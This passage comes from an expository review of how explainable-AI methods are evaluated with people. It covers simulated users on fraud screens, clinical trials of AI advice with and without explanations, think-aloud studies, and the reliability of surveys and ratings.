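A simulated user that receives the fraud score can do reasonably well just by flagging every payment that scores above some cut-off. Martin and colleagues checked for this by comparing each simulated user's regret with the fraud model's. The simulated user had lower regret with every explanation, so they inferred that it was using more than the score.

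But the control, which had no explanation to use, also improved, from 13.3% to 9.7%. Its improvement must have come from the transaction data or from a cut-off better suited to regret, and the same sources could explain the improvement in the other conditions. So the check is some evidence that the simulated users did more than repeat the fraud model's decisions, but not that they used the explanations. A more direct test would be to shuffle the explanations among payments and see whether regret rises.

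The researchers also tested whether the simulation predicts individual decisions. They used the AUC, which here is the chance that a payment the analyst considered fraudulent gets a higher simulated fraud probability than one the analyst did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The simulated users scored 0.727 with TreeInterpreter, 0.675 with LIME and 0.731 with SHAP. The fraud score already on the analysts' screens scored 0.734, 0.695 and 0.703, so overall the simulated users predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the fraud score did.

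Across the three explanation conditions, analysts approved 145 payments that the simulated users flagged, and 54 of those (37%) were fraudulent. They rejected 119 that the simulated users would have approved, and 13 of those (11%) were fraudulent. With the costs above, rejecting a payment saves money on average when the chance of fraud exceeds 21%, so the simulated users' choices were better on average in both kinds of disagreement. The screen evidently showed predictive information that the analysts did not use. A lack of feedback may be part of the reason. The simulated users had learned from 1,000 labelled payments, whereas the analysts, who regularly hear about their mistakes in live work, were not told about them during the experiment.

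### Asking the analysts about a new screen

Martin and colleagues then used the simulation to test a design that nobody had tried on the analysts, hiding the transaction and showing only the score and the six features in the explanation. The simulated user's regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter (from 7.1% to 7.2%), but rose from 8.1% to 9.7% with SHAP and from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. LIME's explanations tend to repeat the same features, using only 31 of the 112 across all the payments, compared with 104 for TreeInterpreter and 89 for SHAP.

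A screen with six features would be much quicker to read, if analysts could work with it. In short interviews, the three analysts rated from 0 to 4 how much each feature mattered for each reason they might give for a decision, such as a suspicious address. These ratings produced the feature-matching scores described earlier. TreeInterpreter scored slightly higher than LIME, consistent with the simulation. The scores were lower for legitimate payments because, as the analysts explained, all the features matter about equally when nothing is wrong.

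That answer points to a problem that the simulation could not have revealed. Analysts clear a payment by checking that nothing looks odd, and six features may not be enough for that, even if they predict the outcome well. Martin and colleagues call the evidence for the new screen mixed and say the screen needs a user study. The interviews recorded analysts' opinions about features, so they can't show how analysts would decide with the new screen.

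### When the model is wrong

Unlike the fraud studies, a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues separated decisions in which the model's output was correct from those in which it was misleading. The experiment was published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, and Malcom and Smith describe its set-up in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI model gave its own ratings, and about half the participants also saw a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray on which the model based those ratings.

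Each clinician judged two patients without AI, then six with it. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary from a US government patient-safety service, three of the cases came with a deliberately biased model. One model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its heatmap highlighted areas showing signs of age, such as low bone density. The researchers expected clinicians to notice that these areas were irrelevant to pneumonia.

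The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports the results for all four combinations. Unaided accuracy was 73%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The explanations therefore recovered at most a fifth of the lost accuracy, and that difference was not significant. They made about as much difference with the standard model (1.5 points) as with the biased one (2.2), so there is little sign that they helped clinicians tell the two apart.

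This result limits the hope, raised by Chen, Feng and colleagues' theorems, that people who know the subject can spot a model relying on something irrelevant. The clinicians surely knew that bone density does not indicate pneumonia, but they may not have studied the heatmaps or known how to read them. The experiment was also an online survey with a younger than average sample, and doctors at the bedside might be more careful or more hurried.

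A simulation trained for accuracy would probably miss the problem. If the training cases included the biased predictions, the simulated user would learn from the correct answers to discount the model for patients over 80, something the clinicians were not taught. If a researcher instead trained the simulated user on the standard model and tested it on the biased one, it would follow the bad advice because nothing in its training had taught it to doubt the model. That would match the clinicians' result without showing whether a person can learn anything from the heatmap.

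Averaging can also hide the problem. If a tenth of cases had biased predictions, then by the figures above, AI with explanations would still raise overall accuracy by about three points (0.9 × 4.4 − 0.1 × 9.1). A study that reported only this average would support using the system, even though it lowered accuracy for patients over 80.

### Later trials with professionals

Several studies since 2025 have separated the effect of an explanation from that of the AI's answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomised 101 radiologists to different forms of advice from GPT-4, or to none. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a foetus from ultrasound images. The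 explanations for their model's estimates showed similar parts of earlier images. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested explanations that name and locate the features dermatologists look for. A review of 51 imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which neurosurgeons read brain scans with saliency maps.

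| Study | Professionals | With the AI's answer | With an explanation too | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists in four groups | 5.0 points above unaided accuracy | 12.2 points above | 7.2 points (p = 0.040) |
| Chanda and colleagues | 76 dermatologists | 79.9% balanced accuracy | 82.7% | 2.8 points (p = 0.013) |
| Neurosurgeons in the review | 35 neurosurgeons | 87.7% accuracy | 88.5% | 0.8 points, not significant |
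| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 clinicians | 15.7 days' average error | 14.3 days | 1.4 days (p = 0.6) |

The radiology result is the largest and needs the most careful interpretation. The best-performing explanations set out GPT-4's reasoning step by step, but asking for them also made its diagnoses more accurate (80% correct, against 75% for the plain answer), so the radiologists received better advice as well as more explanation. The step-by-step format still did better in a regression that controlled for the correctness of the advice, but it brought no significant gain on cases where the advice was equally right or equally wrong in every format. The comparison group's plain answers also averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief explanation, so this was not a strict no-explanation control.

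Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians catch its errors. Their figures support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with a list of five possible diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice 30% of the time with the reasoning and between 63% and 80% of the time with the list. With the plain answer, they followed it 25% to 31% of the time, about as often as with the reasoning. These results are closer to Jabbour and colleagues' finding than Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion suggests.

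The gain Chanda and colleagues found is modest but fairly well supported, and it suggests that explanations in a profession's own terms may do better than generic heatmaps. However, the dermatologists always saw the explanations on images they had already diagnosed, and a second look may have helped by itself. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a lung cancer study, has the same, more basic flaw as the old anaesthesiology experiment. Its 20 physicians estimated patients' outcomes first unaided and then with a model and SHAP together, so the improvement in accuracy from 0.57 to 0.65 can't be attributed to SHAP.

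Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance directly. They counted it as appropriate when a clinician relied on the model for an image where it was more accurate than the clinician, or did not rely on it where it was less accurate. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of estimates with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.3). The clinicians would have done best by copying the model, whose average error was 9.4 days, so they lost more accuracy by trusting it too little than by trusting it too much. Clinicians in the *JAMA* study, by contrast, relied too heavily on their model. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites recent controlled studies by Cabitza and colleagues in which ignoring good advice was more common and more damaging than following bad advice.

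Some results are more favourable to explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a study in which clinicians with explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations of the individual image than with comparisons to typical cases. The format of an explanation seems to matter, so the fraud result, which covers only three kinds of feature attribution, may not hold for explanations in general.

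Expertise also matters, but its effects are hard to predict. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. Testing only crowd workers would have underestimated those physicians' resistance. Averages also hide differences within a profession. Of Chanda and colleagues' 76 dermatologists, 34 improved with explanations, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of Nicolson and colleagues' clinicians also did worse, and neither their age, their experience nor their earlier opinions of AI predicted which ones.

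## Think-aloud studies: how experts use or ignore an explanation

Records of decisions show that 20 of the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study did worse with explanations, but not why. They may have misread the explanations, trusted them too much, or looked less closely at the images. In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they do the task, and researchers review the recordings to identify what each person noticed, used and dismissed.

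### Which thoughts people can report

Psychologists distrusted this kind of evidence for much of the twentieth century. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that it is sound within limits, which they derived from a simple model of memory. Short-term memory holds the few items a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time, and people can report little else. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can say "315" on the way, because they have to hold that number to go on. But people can't report how they got 7 from 3 + 4, because they retrieve the answer from long-term memory without intermediate steps.

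With practice, more of a skill becomes automatic in this way. An analyst who has reviewed thousands of payments may see at once that an address is wrong and have only the conclusion to report. But Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, point to studies in which experts voiced a good deal of planning, evaluation and reasoning, though they accept that what experts say is usually an incomplete record of their thinking.

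Thinking aloud can change how people do a task, depending on what the researcher asks them to say. In Ericsson and Simon's model, saying thoughts already in words has no effect, while putting images into words slows people down without changing what they do. In an experiment by Karpf, 40 people who thought aloud solved as many puzzles as 20 who worked in silence, but took about 50% longer. Asking for reasons does change what people do, because it makes them think of things they otherwise would not have. In an experiment by Gagné and Smith, people told to give a reason for every move in a puzzle solved it in fewer moves.

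Later experiments found exceptions, in which thinking aloud changed accuracy at simple addition and at choosing between two gambles. The safest course is to have some participants do the task in silence and compare the results. Researchers also shouldn't take decision times from a think-aloud session, which matters to a merchant who wants to know how many seconds an explanation adds to a decision.

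The alternative is a retrospective report, given after the task. If the task was short and the question comes immediately, participants still have some of their thoughts in short-term memory. After 50 payments, analysts mix up the cases, and if asked a general question such as "how did you use the explanations?", they may describe how they think the job should be done rather than what they did. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) reports that speech recorded during decisions gave more material, and more insight into the steps of a decision, than later reports.

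### From recordings to findings

Researchers often use written or recorded cases, since a doctor who voiced every possible diagnosis during a live consultation would frighten the patient. They start with warm-up exercises, because most people instinctively explain themselves to the listener rather than just voice their thoughts. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023) asked oncologists to talk through their choice of shoes that morning. The researchers accepted "It is raining outside, so I should not wear white shoes" as a thought, but corrected people who explained why they had chosen brown ones.

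During the task, the researcher says little beyond a reminder to keep talking. An analyst who is asked "Did you use the explanation?" can say yes without having looked at it. If the analyst remarks, unprompted, that the explanation lists the delivery address but the address belongs to a freight forwarder, that is much stronger evidence. Ericsson and Simon make this point about questions in general, and add that a question can hint at what the researcher considers important and so change how the person handles the next case.

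The researchers then transcribe the recordings, divide them into segments (often one per decision) and label each segment with codes such as "rejects the explanation". Two people should code the same segments independently, because a code that only one reader can see in the transcript is poor evidence. When a code is rare, the percentage of segments on which they agree can be misleadingly high. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 decisions as influenced by the explanation, but have only three of those decisions in common. They agree on 86 decisions, but would agree on 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22, which is a poor result.

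Many teams settle coding differences by discussion. In Anjara and colleagues' study, two coders worked separately on half the transcripts, agreed on a scheme, and then coded the full set together. This produces one set of codes but doesn't show how often independent coders would have disagreed.

### Oncologists and a relapse score

Anjara and colleagues asked ten oncologists from one hospital department in Madrid to look at mock screens from a system that predicts whether lung cancer will return after treatment. Each screen gave a risk of relapse, such as 61%, and explained it by showing two or three influential patients from the training data. For the first case, the oncologists saw the score alone and then with the explanation. Both times, the researchers asked, "Can you tell me what you are thinking?"

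Seven of the ten said the explanation confused or misled them. Some thought the system had calculated the risk from the two or three patients on the screen, when it had learned from more than a thousand. One rejected the score for the second case because the patient shown for comparison had received different surgery and treatment. Others saw only a table of facts they had entered themselves, and asked which of those facts raised the risk. Several wanted to change the treatment on screen and see how the risk changed.

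The sessions revealed some needs that the developers had not heard about in months of collecting requirements from clinicians, including how the system should indicate its accuracy. A simulated user could not have found the main problem, because it has no beliefs about where the score came from. However, the oncologists were commenting on a display rather than making a decision, so the sessions show how they understood the explanation but not whether they would have acted on it.

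### Intensive-care clinicians and treatment advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to choose treatments for four real patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The clinicians decided whether to start, raise, lower or stop intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician, a well-known model. It sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and test results, and recommends whichever of 25 dose combinations it estimates would save the most lives in that group.

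Each clinician decided one case without AI, one with the recommendation in words, one with a SHAP chart added, and one with a chart of five alternative treatments. Clinicians matched the AI on both treatments 33% of the time without seeing its recommendation and about 42% of the time when they saw it, whichever display they had. The explanations did not increase agreement, but clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with the words alone.

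The researchers coded 12.6 hours of speech with 23 codes and found four patterns.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It changed none of their decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They took some parts of it and rejected, adjusted or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | They accepted all of it when unsure, and otherwise none |
| Trust | 2 | They took at least part of it every time |

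The largest group helps explain why agreement was a poor measure. One clinician didn't object to the recommended vasopressor, but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if they didn't work. A simple agreement rate would count this as rejecting the advice. Others accepted the fluids but refused the vasopressor, or accepted the treatment but changed the dose. Similarly, a fraud analyst may escalate a payment because of an explanation, which neither follows nor overrules the model.

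The clinicians' comments also revealed a problem with the SHAP chart. One clinician could not see why low blood urea nitrogen should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors, and went against the AI's recommendation. The chart could not have answered that question because it explained only why the model had put the patient in a particular group, a limit that Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge. Another clinician had expected the recommendation to depend on a different measurement, and described spending mental energy guessing where it came from. The chart of alternatives worked better for a clinician who had meant to restart vasopressors, saw that few colleagues had done so for similar patients, and gave fluids instead. Nobody can say whether that was an improvement, because the best treatment for these patients is unknown.

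Clinicians who ignored the AI never mentioned it in three of their 21 decisions. Their silence is hard to interpret because they may not have read the advice, or they may have dismissed it too quickly to put into words. One of these clinicians said that the advice had prompted more thought about vasopressors than usual, so it had an effect that the final decision did not show.

The share of clinicians who ignored the AI probably depends on the cases. Sivaraman and colleagues chose moments when the model disagreed with common practice, and clinicians might accept more advice from a model that usually agreed with them. Eleven clinicians also said they would gather more information at the bedside, for example with an ultrasound scan. A simulation built from the same records would lack that information.

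### How intuition decides whether an explanation changes reliance

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, could compare what people said with whether they were right, which neither medical study could do. Their 26 participants were not domain experts, but most worked or studied in technical fields, and 42% called themselves experts in machine learning. Half judged from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from short biographies.

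Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then the same 16 with a model's prediction and an explanation, thinking aloud only the second time. The model was wrong on six of them. The explanation was LIME for half the cases and, for the other half, two similar past cases, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. With similar cases, participants were right about 71% of the time on both incomes and biographies. With LIME, they were right 61% of the time on incomes and 64% on biographies, little better than the 60% or 61% they scored alone. When the model was wrong, LIME made them less accurate than they had been alone, but similar cases did not.

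Working alone is not a no-explanation control, and on the second attempt participants also saw each case again and thought aloud. Chen, Liao and colleagues note that having to speak may have made people engage more than they normally would. The comparison between LIME and similar cases is fairer because the conditions were otherwise the same.

The recordings suggest that participants overruled the model for three kinds of reasons. Some had a strong view of the answer, such as the participant who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and decided to ignore the prediction. Some had views about particular features and objected to the weight the explanation gave them. Others saw a sign that the model was unreliable on the case in front of them, or distrusted models in general on matters such as gender. An explanation could therefore reduce reliance only if it showed participants something they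 could judge using one of these intuitions. People who had no view of their own and found nothing to object to tended to follow the model.

In 18 cases, a participant who had been right alone switched to the model's wrong answer after seeing the LIME explanation. A table of results would not distinguish these errors, but the recordings show how they differed. In eight cases the participant admitted having little idea and deferred to the model, in six the explanation seemed sensible to the participant, and in four the participant disagreed with the explanation but followed the model anyway. A better explanation might help the people who were persuaded by a bad one, but it's unlikely to help those who followed the model despite disagreeing with the explanation.

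Similar cases helped mainly by exposing the model's mistakes. When participants had been right alone and the model was wrong, they kept their right answer 13 times out of 15 if the model had also been wrong about both similar cases, and 11 times out of 23 otherwise. Most of those who kept their answer after seeing both mistakes said the mistakes made them doubt the model, and then gave their own account of where it had gone wrong. This suggests they were not simply copying the true answers on display.

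The two coders did not know which decisions were correct, so they could not assume that the reasoning was good because the decision was right. A weakness is that they coded four participants together and then divided up the rest, so most decisions had only one coder.

Domain experts would probably use these intuitions in different proportions. The participants who raised the general limitations of AI mostly had machine-learning experience, which few fraud analysts have. Analysts are likely to have stronger views about the answer, as the intensive-care clinicians did. One clinician chose fluids because the patient was young and had no heart problems, and the AI's advice made no difference.

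### Whether spoken reasons are after-the-fact stories

In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson gave a well-known reason to doubt all this. They showed that when people were asked why they had done something, they were often no better than onlookers at identifying what had influenced them. An analyst might reject a payment on a hunch and then find a respectable reason for it, perhaps in the explanation itself.

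Ericsson and Simon reply that inaccurate reports of this kind come from asking people about things they never attended to, often long after the event, so that they have to guess. Speech during a task reports what someone is attending to, which is a more modest claim than reporting what caused the decision. That seems right, but it protects only part of what researchers record. A clinician who reads out a blood pressure is reporting attention. A clinician who says that fluids are right because the patient is young may have recognised the type of case in an instant and be justifying the choice to the researcher. The studies above contain plenty of speech like that. (The reply also depends on how human short-term memory works, so it does nothing for the rationales that an LLM user writes.)

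Ericsson and Simon treat spoken reports as data to be checked against other behaviour, like any other measurement. If an analyst claims to disregard explanations that mention the buyer's device, a researcher can attach such explanations to 20 payments and see whether they change the analyst's decisions. The 13 out of 15 result above comes from a check of this kind, but a weak one, because it used the same participants whose comments had suggested it.

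Some think-aloud findings hold even if the reasons experts give are not what drove their decisions. An oncologist who thinks that two patients produced the risk score has misunderstood the system, regardless of what drives the eventual decision. Think-aloud evidence is therefore strongest on what experts misread or look for and can't find, and weaker on why they made a particular choice.

### What a handful of participants can show

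Think-aloud sessions take a lot of skilled people's time, so samples are small. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) had three participants. They tried a display that shows rules extracted from a random forest beside feature attributions from LIME and two versions of SHAP. The random forest predicted whether ice in clouds would appear in a weather model's output, in observations or in both. Two participants specialised in visualisation, and only one worked with weather data.

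All three participants said they could tell which features drove a prediction, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made it. The weather specialist had the most trouble connecting the rules with the attributions. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues put this down to the specialist having less background in explanation methods. That may be true, but with only one such participant, they can't separate the effect of background from that person's own habits. The researchers describe the evaluation as preliminary.

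The limits of such samples can be calculated. If a share p of the relevant people would show some behaviour in a session, the chance of seeing it at least once among n participants is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A study with five participants will probably miss a behaviour that 10% of people show, since the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. If none of the five shows the behaviour, its rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. For n participants, this upper limit is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

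| Participants | Chance of seeing a 10% behaviour | Chance of seeing a 30% behaviour | Highest plausible rate if nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 66% | 63% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | 26% |
| 24 | 92% | over 99% | 12% |

These figures are optimistic. They hold only if participants are a random sample, but Anjara and colleagues' oncologists work together and may have picked up the same views. The behaviour must also always show in what people say. If it shows only half the time, the probability that at least one of five participants reveals a behaviour found in 10% of people is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The cases also have to give the behaviour a chance to occur, so a study of whether people follow bad advice has to include some.

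Observed rates are just as uncertain. Half of the 24 clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study negotiated with the AI, but the 95% interval runs from 29% to 71%. Seven of the ten oncologists were confused, with an interval of 35% to 93%. Counting decisions instead of people doesn't help much, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

A single clear case is still enough to show that a misreading can happen. If one of the merchant's analysts says that a red bar proves fraud while rejecting an honest customer, the merchant has a good idea of how the mistake came about. That may be enough reason to reword the label, since doing so takes almost no effort. But the session is weak evidence of how many other analysts make the same mistake, and it is no evidence that the new label would reduce the merchant's losses. To find out whether it would, the merchant would have to measure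 decisions with each label, on enough payments to include a useful number of frauds.

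## Surveys and ratings: what practitioners say about explanations

The merchant could also ask its analysts whether the explanations help. A questionnaire takes only a few minutes, so all the fraud analysts can answer it. The usefulness of their answers depends on what they have seen beforehand and how the questions are worded.

### Needs, ratings and preferences

Before building anything, researchers ask people how they work, what goes wrong and what an explanation would have to contain. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) reports 22 interviews with data scientists and others who work with models in industry. But people often leave out needs that they discover only when they use a system. Anjara and colleagues' think-aloud sessions, for example, revealed needs that had not come up in months of asking clinicians.

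People rate an explanation after using it. In Jesus and colleagues' study, for example, fraud analysts scored each explanation on a five-point scale. A rating reflects experience with actual cases, but the person still has to guess how they would have done without the explanation.

A stated preference is a choice between designs, and the respondent may have seen only a mock-up. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners, designed to find out which version of a tool they preferred. Participants often used all the versions and asked for a way to switch between them. A vote count alone would have identified one preferred version without showing that participants wanted several.

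### Sampling a small profession

Opinion pollsters usually question a tiny fraction of a huge population. A fraud desk is so small that a survey may reach most of it, which makes the result more precise. Suppose 12 of 20 analysts answer, and nine of them (75%) call the explanations useful. The usual 95% margin of error for 12 answers is about 25 percentage points either way. For a small population it shrinks by a factor of

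√((N − n) / (N − 1)),

where N is the number of analysts on the desk and n is the number who answer. Here the factor is √(8/19) = 0.65, so the margin falls to about 16 points. If all 20 answered, there would be no sampling error for this desk, though the answers would still be weak evidence about analysts at other companies.

The calculation assumes that the 12 who answered are a random sample, but respondents rarely are. They tend to have time to spare or a strong opinion. If the merchant knows nothing about the other eight, the share of the desk that finds the explanations useful could be anywhere from 45% (nine of 20) to 85% (17 of 20). Getting those eight to reply would probably improve the result more than a better questionnaire would.

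Researchers who want practitioners from many organisations rarely have a list to sample from. Some use a snowball sample, in which participants pass the invitation on to colleagues. This reaches specialists easily, but they tend to know each other and think alike. Open invitations with a reward attract some people who want only the reward. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, offered data scientists $20 for completing a survey and discarded 56 of the 253 responses because they contained gibberish or the same text in every open question.

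### Response bias and wording

People tend to agree with survey statements whatever their content, and to rate a product generously when its developer is in the room. Anonymity normally reduces this politeness, but in a small team an analyst's job title and years of service may be enough to identify them. Analysts also have a reason to rate explanations poorly if they suspect that the explanations are a step towards automating their jobs.

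Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements makes it easier to spot respondents who agree automatically. It also helps to ask about things respondents can know. An analyst can say whether they read the list of features before rejecting a particular payment, but will find it much harder to judge whether the list made their decisions more accurate, especially if nobody tells them which decisions were wrong.

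People also use rating scales differently, and in a small sample one generous rater can change the average a lot. With three analysts per condition, one who scores everything two points higher raises that condition's average by two-thirds of a point. Having everyone rate every version removes most of this problem, but the order in which people see them then has to vary.

### Satisfaction with an empty explanation

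Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether ratings can distinguish a real explanation from an empty one. They asked 189 members of the public to choose the age at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to collect the most money over their lifetimes. Everyone did ten practice scenarios and saw the best answer after each. A third of them got no explanation of that answer. Another third read an empty explanation, such as that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The rest read an explanation with a reason, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. All three groups then did ten more scenarios without explanations.

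In the test, answers were off by an average of 2.52 years in the group that had read real explanations, 3.05 years in the group with empty ones and 2.87 years in the group with none. This is good evidence that people learned more from real explanations than from empty ones (p = 0.0025). There is weaker evidence that they learned more than they would have from seeing the right answers alone. The difference in error between those two groups was not significant (p = 0.07), but the difference in bonus payments was (p = 0.04). Bonuses fell with each year of error and reached zero at four.

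The two groups that received explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that provided them. Their average scores were equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale, though only just (p = 0.048). But two of the three statements averaged into each score were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration. Participants also rated three statements about whether the explanations had helped. The real explanations scored somewhat higher on these, but the researchers could establish neither a difference (p = 0.09) nor equivalence (p = 0.42). The satisfaction result therefore mostly reflects enjoyment, and ratings of helpfulness alone might have shown a difference between the two kinds of explanation in a larger sample.

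People who rated the explanations as more helpful also made smaller errors in the test (r = −0.32). This may not be evidence in favour of ratings, because participants saw their error and bonus after every test answer, before they filled in the questionnaire. Those who had done well may have thought better of everything that came before. A merchant that wants independent ratings could collect them before telling analysts how they did.

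Participants were learning an unfamiliar rule and took the test unaided, so the experiment is closer to teaching than to decision support. Shymanski and colleagues suggest their findings apply most strongly to teaching systems, and mention evidence that experts' ratings are more informative than lay people's.

### A preference that reversed with the task

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared ratings with performance on actual decisions. Participants saw photographs of 24 meals and a simulated AI's judgement of whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

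In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision, the kind of forward simulation described earlier. In the other, 102 people made the decision themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw its recommendation without an explanation, and 65 saw recommendations with each type of explanation in turn.

| Task | Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|---|
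| Predicting the AI's answer | Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| | Share preferring this type | 62% | 38% |
| | Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Making the decision | Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.92 |
| | Share preferring this type | 37% | 63% |
| | Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI's answer preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while people who had to decide for themselves preferred explanations that listed ingredients. People's preferences in one task are therefore a poor guide to their preferences in another, even when the screens are almost the same. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people predicting the AI favour the explanation that takes less mental effort because they have to study it, while people making their own decisions can skip the explanation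 and accept the recommendation.

The deciders preferred the ingredient list, but they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with it than with the other explanation (48% against 63%, p = 0.01). Researchers usually cite this result against ratings, and it is a serious one, but the preference was not simply mistaken. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two types, and people did slightly better with the ingredient list when the AI was right. If the point estimates are right, the list would therefore give higher overall accuracy with an AI that was wrong less than about one time in six. Someone who wants to avoid rejecting good advice might reasonably choose it.

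Ratings also agreed with accuracy on the larger question of whether to explain at all. People rated the AI as more helpful with explanations than without (3.78 against 3.26), and they were more accurate with them (74% against 68%). The evidence for that gain in accuracy is weaker than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the analysis treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent. However, the researchers repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and found the same main results.

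They also ran think-aloud sessions with 11 people, mostly graduate students, who made the decisions themselves. Eight of the 11 preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as had the people who predicted the AI's decisions. Thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations more closely, although they also came from a different population. Either way, a preference that an analyst expresses at the end of a think-aloud session may not hold in ordinary work.

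### Whether a rating predicts a decision

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, looked for a connection between how people rated each explanation and whether they then predicted the model's output correctly. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons behind the model's output. In the counterfactual part of the experiment, they also predicted how the output would change if the same case were altered. If people can recognise a helpful explanation, their predictions should be correct more often after they give a high rating.

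Hase and Bansal found no evidence of an association between ratings and accuracy. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points (95% interval). On census records, the interval was −2.6 to +5.3. They note that they have not ruled out an association, and the intervals allow for a large one. At the top of either interval, an explanation rated 6 would go with accuracy roughly 20 points higher than one rated 2.

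Average ratings for whole methods only partly matched the gains in accuracy. On census records, LIME had both the highest rating (5.36) and the largest gain. An explanation that combined four methods had the second-highest rating (5.10) but the smallest gain. People may have liked it because it contained so much, which would also make it hard to use.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, made a similar comparison with professionals. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set fluid and vasopressor doses for patients with sepsis. The AI advice came from the AI Clinician, the model that Sivaraman and colleagues had used. After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients under four conditions: the patient's data alone, a chart of other doctors' prescriptions, the AI's suggested doses,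 and those doses plus the five features that contributed most to the model's grouping of the patient.

The AI's suggestion moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose with the data alone. When an explanation accompanied the suggestion, the average shift was 85 ml an hour. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. The explanation therefore had no detectable influence beyond that of the suggestion. Doctors afterwards rated the explanation's usefulness from 1 to 5, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely they had followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are of doubtful value for assessing explanations with clinical experts.

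That conclusion goes further than the data. The doctors rated the explanations low on average (2.22 among trainees and 1.97 among consultants), and the explanations made no difference to their prescriptions, so opinion and behaviour agreed at the group level. The missing correlation is across individual doctors, and there are good reasons not to expect one. A doctor who used the explanation to see that a suggestion was bad would rate the explanation as useful and then depart from the suggestion. Another might have chosen the suggested dose anyway, without reading the explanation. Following the advice also doesn't make a prescription right, and nobody knows the best dose for these patients.

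Together, the four experiments show that ratings are unreliable for choosing between explanations, which is what developers most often use them for. The experiments are much weaker evidence that ratings contain no information. People did better when asked whether explanations in general were worth having, and worse when the difference was something they could not observe, such as how many of the AI's mistakes they had missed.

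### Finding a problem and measuring how common it is

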